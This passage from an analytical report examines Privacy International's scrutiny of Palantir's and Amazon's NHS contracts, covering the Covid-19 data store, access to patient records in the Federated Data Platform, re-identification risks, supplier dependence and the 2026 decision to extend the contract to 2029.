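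PI also reports that, according to the ICO, the redacted sections did not concern data collection. This supports the government's assurance about patient records. It does less to settle whether disclosure is in the public interest, because people can also have an interest in whether a company faces any penalty for reading out medical advice that the NHS has withdrawn. The department had argued that the public mainly cared about personal data, which the hidden clauses did not concern, and by PI's account the ICO reasoned similarly.

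Commercial confidentiality is a reasonable ground for withholding, at least for a few years, a liability limit or notice period that Amazon does not offer to others. It is a poor reason to withhold the remedy for uncorrected medical advice, because patients bear the risk. It could not have justified withholding the purpose, the type of content or the price, which the department disclosed ten months late.

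### Palantir and the Covid-19 data store

Palantir's origins help explain why campaigners reacted more strongly to it than to Amazon. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, recruited Alex Karp in 2004 to run Palantir, which would adapt PayPal's fraud detection technology to search government data for terrorists. Liberty Investigates' *The state of Palantir* notes that the CIA's venture capital arm was an early investor. Palantir's main product is now Foundry, software for joining and analysing an organisation's separate data sets. Gotham, a related product for police and intelligence agencies, connects people, places and events.

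In March 2020 NHS England began using Foundry for its Covid-19 data store under an emergency contract that cost £1. The store combined data that the health service had held in many places. NHS England's *Data Protection Impact Assessment NHS COVID-19 Data Store* (2022) lists 35 kinds of data, from hospital admissions and virus tests to oxygen supplies, and says the list is incomplete.

In a letter dated 29 April, Privacy International (2020) and four other groups (Big Brother Watch, Foxglove, medConfidential and Open Rights Group) put ten questions to Palantir's advisers on privacy and civil liberties. They asked:

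1. whether information put into Foundry would feed into other products such as Gotham;
2. what types of data Palantir was processing;
3. whether it had access to patient records, and how it would protect confidentiality;
4. whether it had assessed the risks to data protection, and would publish the assessment;
5. how the NHS would keep the analysis after the contract ended;
6. whether Palantir would keep any of it;
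7. how it would make the data anonymous;
8. whether it could use what it had built for the NHS to improve products for other customers;
9. which other countries it was helping with Covid-19;
10. what other agreements it had with the NHS.

They also asked for the contract itself. The fifth question drew on a BuzzFeed News report about a dispute between Palantir and the New York police.

According to Privacy International's *(Sort of) Trust but Verify*, Palantir replied that it was a data processor, a "technical agent" for customers who controlled their own data. It did not rule out access to confidential patient data but said any access would be "strictly at the direction of customers". It referred the question about patient records to the NHS. Asked about other countries, it said it was supporting a range of organisations and pointed to its website, where PI found no details of similar projects.

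### Controller and processor

Data protection law separates the data controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the data processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. If a hospital pays a company to store its X-rays, the hospital is the controller, and the company may not decide to use the X-rays for its own research. Parallel Parliament's *Palantir* (2020) reproduces a June 2020 answer in which the health minister Nadine Dorries confirmed that NHS England was the controller of the data store and Palantir a processor. She also linked to a public list of the data sets.

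PI accused Palantir of "passing the buck to the NHS". This is unfair for several of the questions, because a processor should not announce which of its customer's records it can see, and the law makes the controller responsible for assessing the risks. But Palantir could have answered the questions about its work in other countries and its plans for its own products.

Palantir has since said more about the first question. In BBC Science Focus' *'Our product is used, on occassion, to kill people'*, Nicolas Prettejohn, its head of AI in the UK, says that every client gets a separate copy of the software, and compares this to buying Microsoft Excel. If so, police forces that use Palantir cannot look up NHS patients through it. Separate copies do not settle the eighth question, because engineers can use what they learn from one customer's problems to improve the product for the next without moving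 any data.

According to NHS England's impact assessment, Palantir must return or destroy the data when the contract ends, and the contract provides for secure transfer to a successor. The assessment does not say whether the NHS could still use the analysis it had built in Foundry after moving to another company's software, which was the point of the fifth question.

### How a record without a name can identify someone

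Pseudonymised records have a code in place of the patient's name and NHS number. PI quotes a Guardian report that the data store's records of calls to the NHS 111 advice line might include the caller's gender, postcode and symptoms, and the exact time the call ended.

Suppose one record lists patient 4471 as female, with her full postcode, chest pain as her symptom, and a call that ended at 21.42 on 3 April. A British postcode typically covers about 15 homes. If her neighbour works with the data and remembers her saying that she rang 111 that evening, he can probably work out that she is patient 4471. If her hospital records carry the same code, he can then read those too. A stronger code would not stop him, because he doesn't need to break the code to identify her.

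PI's own examples resemble the NHS case less closely. In one, Harvard researchers identified South Korean patients by decrypting their national identity numbers, which better encryption could have prevented.

Aggregated data, such as the number of calls from each town, are much safer, but a count of one can still identify a person, so NHS England suppressed small numbers. Its website described the 111 data as aggregate, but the impact assessment lists "record level and aggregated 111 data", so PI was right to doubt the public description.

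The neighbour in the example would still need access to the records. According to NHS England, only a small number of its own staff could see identifiable data. Palantir had access to aggregated or de-identified data, and other users had to justify any access to individual pseudonymised records. These controls made misuse by an insider less likely, but they also imply that the data were still personal, and patients had to rely on the controls working.

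### Palantir's other work for the government

PI and the campaign group No Tech For Tyrants then looked beyond the NHS in *All roads lead to Palantir* (2020) and found past or current ties between the company and the Cabinet Office, the police and the Ministry of Defence. PI's web summary also names the Home Office, though according to the revised edition, the Home Office reported having no contracts. After Palantir responded to the first edition, the two groups changed the text to prevent misunderstandings and printed the response in an annex.

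When the groups published, they had received answers to four of their 11 FOI requests. PI called this a failure to abide by the rules. Authorities normally have 20 working days to reply, but the summary does not give the dates of the seven unanswered requests, so readers cannot tell whether those were overdue.

The report asked the government to write human rights safeguards into its purchasing policy, assess the human rights impact of every Palantir contract, and open contracts with technology companies to more public scrutiny. The second request is oddly narrow, since a rival handling the same patient records would pose much the same risks. It would make more sense to require assessments based on the data involved rather than the supplier.

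### How much can an emergency excuse?

NHS England's strongest defence was that it needed to know, within days, where patients, beds and ventilators were. The law requires this kind of impact assessment before work begins. NHS England's assessment gives 15 March 2020 as the project's start date, but its data protection officer signed it in April. The official responsible for patient confidentiality signed on 11 May and noted that the review took place "retrospectively due to urgency". NHS England also gave the need for speed as its reason for not asking patients for their views.

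Urgency is no reason to withhold a contract that both sides have already signed, or a list of data sets already in use, since publishing either takes very little time. It can explain why an assessment does not exist yet. An eight-week delay in the first wave of a pandemic is also easy to forgive, as is awarding a contract without a competition that would have taken months. In May 2020, PI and 26 other signatories replied to the emergency argument in an open letter, saying that rapid responses "should also be appropriate" (Open Knowledge Foundation, *27 organisations and advocates demand answers about NHS COVID datastore*, 2020).

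The NHS's choice of Palantir was also less sudden than "emergency" implies. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021) found that Palantir had demonstrated its software to five NHS experts in San Francisco in January 2020, two months before the contract. The demonstration does not show that anyone had promised Palantir the work, but it gave the company a head start over others that the NHS had not met.

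The excuse also gets weaker with time. The special legal notice that allowed NHS England to collect the data was due to expire in September 2020, but the government extended it to March 2022. In December 2020 Palantir received a new two-year contract worth £23.5m. The news website openDemocracy said this contract went far beyond Covid, into Brexit and general business planning. openDemocracy, represented by Foxglove, began legal action against the government in February 2021. PI was not a party to the case.

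The two sides disagree about who won. In Computer Weekly's *Privacy campaigners hail legal victory over Hancock and Palantir*, openDemocracy says the government agreed not to extend Palantir's contract beyond Covid without consulting the public, and accepted that it had to publish an impact assessment for the new contract. An NHS spokesperson replied that openDemocracy had dropped a "completely spurious claim" because it had no chance of success. Foxglove answered that the government had spent a year insisting it did not have to consult anyone, and invited the NHS to publish the correspondence. Both accounts can be largely true. The case ended without a judgment, so it set no precedent on what the NHS must disclose, and the promise to consult was as much political as legal.

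The ICO's *Department of Health & Social Care (DHSC)* (2026) allowed the department to withhold information about Palantir's 2023 contract for the NHS Federated Data Platform on another ground, that the information concerned the formulation or development of government policy.

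## The NHS Federated Data Platform: control, access and reuse of patient data

The Federated Data Platform (FDP) connects data held by hospitals, regional health boards and NHS England. Like the Covid-19 data store, it runs on Foundry, but it supports the routine work of the health service, so it can't be justified as an emergency measure.

### What the platform does

Take a hospital with an empty slot in an operating theatre on Thursday. As Powell (2026), in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, explains, staff may have to search several computer systems to find out what a patient needs and which theatres are free. With the FDP, the work goes roughly like this:

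1. The hospital connects its waiting list, theatre timetable and other records to its own copy of the FDP. The original systems stay in use.
2. The software puts the records into a common format and links those that belong to the same patient.
3. A scheduler sees the empty slot on one screen, next to the patients who need that kind of operation and how long each has waited.
4. The scheduler chooses a patient and books the slot.
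5. The hospital passes some data to NHS England's national copy, for planning. Names and NHS numbers come out on the way.

NHS England awarded the contract in November 2023 to a group led by Palantir, with Accenture, PwC, Carnall Farrar and NECS as partners. NHS England's *Procurement* values it at £330m over seven years, for up to 240 organisations. IQVIA supplies the privacy software under a separate contract.

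NHS England held a competition this time, but Palantir entered it with an advantage. In June 2023, before choosing a winner, NHS England gave Palantir, without competition, a 12-month contract worth about £25m to keep its pandemic-era products running and move them to the new platform. The award was defensible, because hospitals relied on those products and only Palantir could maintain Foundry, but it was also an early case of supplier dependence.

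### What PI has asked for

Privacy International's (PI's) position on the FDP comes mainly from a document it did not write. In March 2026 it endorsed a briefing by Medact, a charity of health workers. Medact's *Concerns Regarding Palantir Technologies in NHS Data Systems* (2026) asks hospital trusts and regional boards to:

- decline the FDP and any other Palantir product
- tell ministers and NHS England why
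- urge NHS England to end the contract
- tell staff and patients that they will not use the platform
- check their existing contractors for human rights abuses
- look first at in-house or open-source software.

Yan and Sethi's *Why Palantir's UK Health Data System Matters Beyond Surveillance Fears* (2026) quotes a PI legal officer who calls health data a person's "most intimate information" and worries about what could happen "if it were to land in the wrong hands". Gus Hosein appears to have published nothing on the FDP.

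People who argue about the platform often fail to separate who decides how patient data are used, who can see them, and what a later government might do with them. An assurance about one of these issues may not address the others.

### Who decides how the data are used?

The NHS legally controls the patient data in the Federated Data Platform (FDP). Each trust or board is the controller of its own copy, NHS England runs the national one, and Palantir is a processor that must follow instructions. According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, Palantir may not sell NHS data, even in anonymous form, or use them to develop products, for example by training an AI model. The restriction on product development matters because the FDP includes Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, as a minister confirmed in an August 2026 parliamentary answer (UK Parliament, 2026).

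In 2020 PI and four other groups asked Palantir whether it could use its NHS work to improve products for other customers. The FDP contract settles this question for data but not for the experience Palantir gains. At a Health and Social Care Committee hearing in June 2026 (*Oral evidence*, 2026), the Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley said that the contract leaves "know-how" entirely with Palantir. Nigel Shadbolt of the Open Data Institute said that the company will have learned a great deal about how hospitals work. This does not reduce patients' privacy, but it means Palantir can use publicly funded knowledge elsewhere.

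Local control also depends on trusts being free to refuse the FDP. In its October 2025 planning guidance, NHS England said that trusts "should" sign up. Officials told the committee that this was not an order and that trusts with better tools could keep them. Greater Manchester's regional board has declined it, though the minister said that the area's hospitals use the platform.

### Who can see identifiable records?

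Before hospital data reach the national copy, they pass through a holding area called the National Data Integration Tenant (NDIT), where the records still identify patients. Engineers had to apply for access to each dataset there. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported on an internal briefing note about a new "admin" role for outside contractors, and Reuters relayed the report in *Britain's NHS to grant Palantir contractors 'unlimited access' to patient data* (2026). According to *NHS England expands external access to patient data platform amid transparency concerns* (Horton, 2026), the note said that separate applications had become "too inconvenient" and warned of a loss of public confidence.

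NHS England replied that every outsider needs government security clearance and a director's approval, and that it audits access regularly. It has also reportedly accepted the note's proposals to cap the number of outside administrators, limit how long they have access and review their permissions.

NHS England's *Response to the National Data Guardian's request* (2026) says that three Palantir engineers have administrator access so that they can support the platform around the clock. In mid-June another 33 engineers, from various suppliers, had narrower access for particular projects. "Unlimited" may be a fair word for the range of records the three can open, but it poorly describes how many people have such access or what they may lawfully do with it.

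The paperwork was the more serious failure. Nicola Byrne, who advises independently on the use of health data as National Data Guardian, had not known that Palantir staff could see identifiable records. Digital Health's *Data guardian seeks clarification on Palantir patient data access* (2026) reports that the impact assessment she reviewed described this access as limited to the NHS. At the June hearing, the health minister Preet Kaur Gill apologised for what she called an error of wording and said that correcting it did not change who had access. An official added that NHS England's website had been clear on the point since January 2024.

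That defence is weak because an impact assessment should let a watchdog judge the risks, and Byrne could not judge the risks of access that the document ruled out. The new role also changed more than the wording, since it replaced separate permissions with a general one.

Palantir says that using the data for any other purpose would be "technically impossible" because of access controls that the NHS oversees. This overstates the limits on three engineers whose work includes maintaining the platform's security. Vetting, access logs and the law probably restrain them more than the software does. A separate team inside NHS England checks the logs, so NHS England is auditing itself, as Wrigley pointed out. An outside auditor could check them without disrupting the engineers' work.

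### Could a later government reuse the data?

Medact and others fear that the "wrong hands" could belong to a future British government. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The FDP puts records from many places into a common format and gives each patient a code that works across datasets.
2. This makes it quicker and cheaper to search the records of many people at once.
3. Law and contract limit such searches, but a government with a majority can change the law and give the NHS new instructions.
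4. Some future government may want to use health records for policing or deportation.
5. So the FDP makes this kind of use more likely, whatever today's ministers intend.

Experience in the United States shows that a government can change what such software is used for. Alex Bores, a former Palantir employee and now a New York politician, said the company's contract with an investigations branch of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, mainly covered human trafficking and drugs under President Obama. Bores said that after President Trump took office in 2017, officials tried to get access for the branch that carries out deportations. Medact also cites a January 2026 investigation, based partly on leaked documents, which found that an ICE tool draws addresses from the US health department.

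A Medact organiser says Reform UK's immigration plan would involve mining health, police and financial databases. Yan and Sethi report that Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir UK, has said the company would follow a Reform government's directives on this.

NHS England replies that FDP products do not process immigration or residency status, according to the minutes of its *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026). This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the Home Office has its own records of who may stay in the country and would probably want addresses and appointment details from the NHS.

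Palantir denies that police or immigration access would be legal or possible under the contract, according to *Privacy campaigners sound alarm over NHS Palantir deal* (2026). In Medact's *Right of Reply Responses* (2026), the company says that its customers entirely dictate who has access and for what purpose. This is a good answer to the concern that Palantir would pass records to the Home Office on its own initiative, but it doesn't address the possibility that a customer could order it to do so.

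The risk is real, but its size and how much the FDP adds to it are less clear. The police can already ask the NHS for information in homicide and missing person cases, and a determined government could pass a law requiring hospitals to hand over records even without the platform. But linked data make it easier to search everyone's records, much as the new bank checks on benefit claimants go further than asking a bank about one suspect. Removing names from the national copy makes searching harder, but anyone who holds the key to the coding can re-identify patients.

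Assurances about the platform's scope already warrant some caution. In 2023 the health secretary, Victoria Atkins, told MPs that "GP data will not be part of the national platform". By April 2026 an NHS web page said that some FDP data may have come from GP records. Both statements could be true, because a hospital may hold information that a GP sent it, but few patients who heard Atkins's assurance would have expected the platform to include data from GP records.

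### Would the danger remain without Palantir?

Tom Bartlett, an NHS technologist who helped build the FDP and supports it, told Yan and Sethi that "you could pull Palantir out" but "the danger remains". A later government could still order the NHS to connect its data to the Home Office's. How far he is right depends on which objections would remain if the NHS changed supplier.

| Objection | Would it remain with another supplier? |
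|---|---|
| Palantir works for ICE and the Israeli military | No |
| Some patients and doctors refuse to take part because of Palantir | Mostly not |
| US authorities might demand data from an American company | Yes, if the new supplier is American |
| Outside engineers can see identifiable records | Yes, unless NHS staff do the work |
| Someone could trace a coded record back to a patient | Yes |
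| A later government could order a new use | Yes |

The objections in the first two rows matter. If enough patients withhold their data, the platform works less well for everyone. In February 2026 the British Medical Association said it would tell doctors to limit their use of the FDP because of Palantir. On American law, NHS England says that all the data stay in the UK and that the contract bars staff abroad from seeing personal data. Whether these restrictions would defeat an American court order is a separate legal question.

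PI commented on how broad and personal the data are, which would be just as true of a platform built in-house. Critics of the FDP hold up Greater Manchester's regional system as the better model, but that system links GP and social care records as well as hospital data, so it would be at least as useful to a future Home Office. Matt Hennessy, the board's chief data officer, says the board worked for a long time to win public trust and respects patients' opt-outs, but a new law could override those opt-outs too.

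Removing Palantir might still reduce the risk a little, since a company that has built deportation tools already has the software and experience. But anyone who accepts the reuse argument should want limits on every linked system, whoever runs it. Shadbolt told MPs that designers should build in barriers to misuse rather than rely on goodwill. Bartlett asks whether the alternative is to keep NHS data in such a bad state that nobody can use them for good or ill. There are other alternatives, but Medact's demand that hospitals reject the FDP does not by itself provide a better one.

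### What has the platform achieved?

The risks would be easier to accept if the benefits were clear. In March 2026 the health minister Baroness Merron said, in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that the FDP had enabled nearly 100,000 extra operations and removed over 600,000 patients from waiting lists. She also credited it with a 15% cut in unnecessary bed days and a 10% improvement in cancer diagnosis. Another minister said it could bring benefits of up to £2.4bn over time, about seven times the contract's full value.

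Hennessy explained that a hospital with better records can quickly take patients off its waiting list if they have died, already had treatment or no longer need it. Removing 600,000 people from waiting lists therefore does not mean treating 600,000 people, and those still waiting don't necessarily see a doctor any sooner.

The figure for extra operations depends on how many the hospitals would have done anyway. Wrigley told the committee about a British Medical Journal article which said that Chelsea and Westminster, one of the platform's showcase hospitals, measured its improvement against the period just after the pandemic. Hospitals were still recovering then, so some of the increase would probably have happened without the FDP. Foxglove reported in June that a third of trusts using the tools were doing fewer operations than before. Foxglove's figure has the same weakness, because those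 trusts might have done even fewer without the platform.

It is also unclear how many trusts use the FDP. NHS England said that 117 of 134 acute hospital trusts were benefiting by the end of March 2026, against a target of 100. But Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) says that 29 trusts counted as benefiting had not used the system at all, according to FOI responses. The group, which campaigns through the courts, adds that the statistics regulator has called a figure the government has repeated misleading.

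Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think-tank, told MPs "I don't think we know yet" whether the FDP works. Hennessy thought it did help trusts that had relied on spreadsheets and paper. NHS England has commissioned an independent evaluation led by Imperial College London, but the final report is not due until 2029.

### Supplier dependence

Supplier dependence means that leaving a supplier costs so much that the customer loses its bargaining power. The NHS has guarded against this on paper. NHS England owns the common data format and the products it commissioned, it can export data at any time, and the contract sets out how to move to a successor. Gloucestershire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *NHS Federated Data Platform* adds that the contract specifies open standards, which make it easier to connect other companies' software.

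Palantir still owns Foundry. Hennessy compared the FDP to a bank vault with safe-deposit boxes, where customers who change banks can take their belongings but must leave some of the vault's tools behind. A hospital that left after building its theatre scheduling in Foundry could take its waiting list, but would probably have to rebuild some of the software. Hospitals that had the poorest systems before the FDP are most at risk because they have the least to fall back on. NHS England says it is training its own engineers, but an official told MPs that cuts would leave it and the regional boards with fewer staff.

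Leaving Palantir is possible, since the housing ministry used its own technology to replace the company's system for matching Ukrainian refugees with British hosts. The FDP is much larger, and Rob Thompson, the NHS's chief digital officer, said that changes of this kind take one to three years. Development would also have to stop while the new platform caught up.

### The decision of November 2026

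NHS England committed only to the first three years of the contract, which end in March 2027. The often-mentioned "break clause" is the option not to extend it. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) criticised the public sector's dependence on a few large technology companies, including Palantir. The committee urged the government to leave the contract in 2027, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"* (2026). According to the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), the government promised a strategy against such dependence in October but would not say whether it would leave.

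By then a replacement in March 2027 was barely realistic. The original competition had taken more than 15 months, and in June officials could not say whether a new supplier could be ready in time.

James Frith, a health minister, announced in the Commons on 16 November 2026 that Palantir would keep the contract until March 2029. *UK to end Palantir's NHS data platform contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new tender will start in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. The tender will emphasise open standards and give British technology more room, though foreign companies can bid. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" but did not say whether Palantir may bid. *Palantir and the NHS*, an early December summary by the campaign group EveryDoctor, gives the same end date.

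The timetable is very tight. If the tender starts in July 2027, it will finish around January 2029, two months before the contract ends. An October start would leave no time to move hospitals to a new system. The 2023 contract allowed extensions up to March 2031, so unless ministers have given up those options, the end date depends on ministers keeping their word. They may also have to choose the next supplier before Imperial's final report appears.

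Good Law Project called the decision a win because the government had set an end date and admitted "over-dependence" on one supplier. Foxglove objected that Palantir would receive public money for two more years and could use the time to entrench itself. Foxglove's *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (Hegarty, 2026) quotes an email in which Palantir's chief lobbyist told MPs how the company would prepare for future contracts. Both groups want Palantir out and warn about the next two years, so they differ mainly in how far they trust the government's promise. Foxglove's caution is better founded. Good Law Project writes of British firms replacing Palantir, but Frith did not rule the company out, and Thompson had told MPs that nothing stops it from bidding for government work.

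The government said it needed the extension to protect continuity of care. In *One end date is not an exit*, the blogger EuropeanPowell (2026) reports Foxglove's reply that the contract already obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after it ends. If so, ministers could have let the contract end in March 2027 without leaving hospitals unsupported. They would presumably have had to pay for the support, so the saving might have been small, but Palantir would have entered the next competition as an outgoing supplier.
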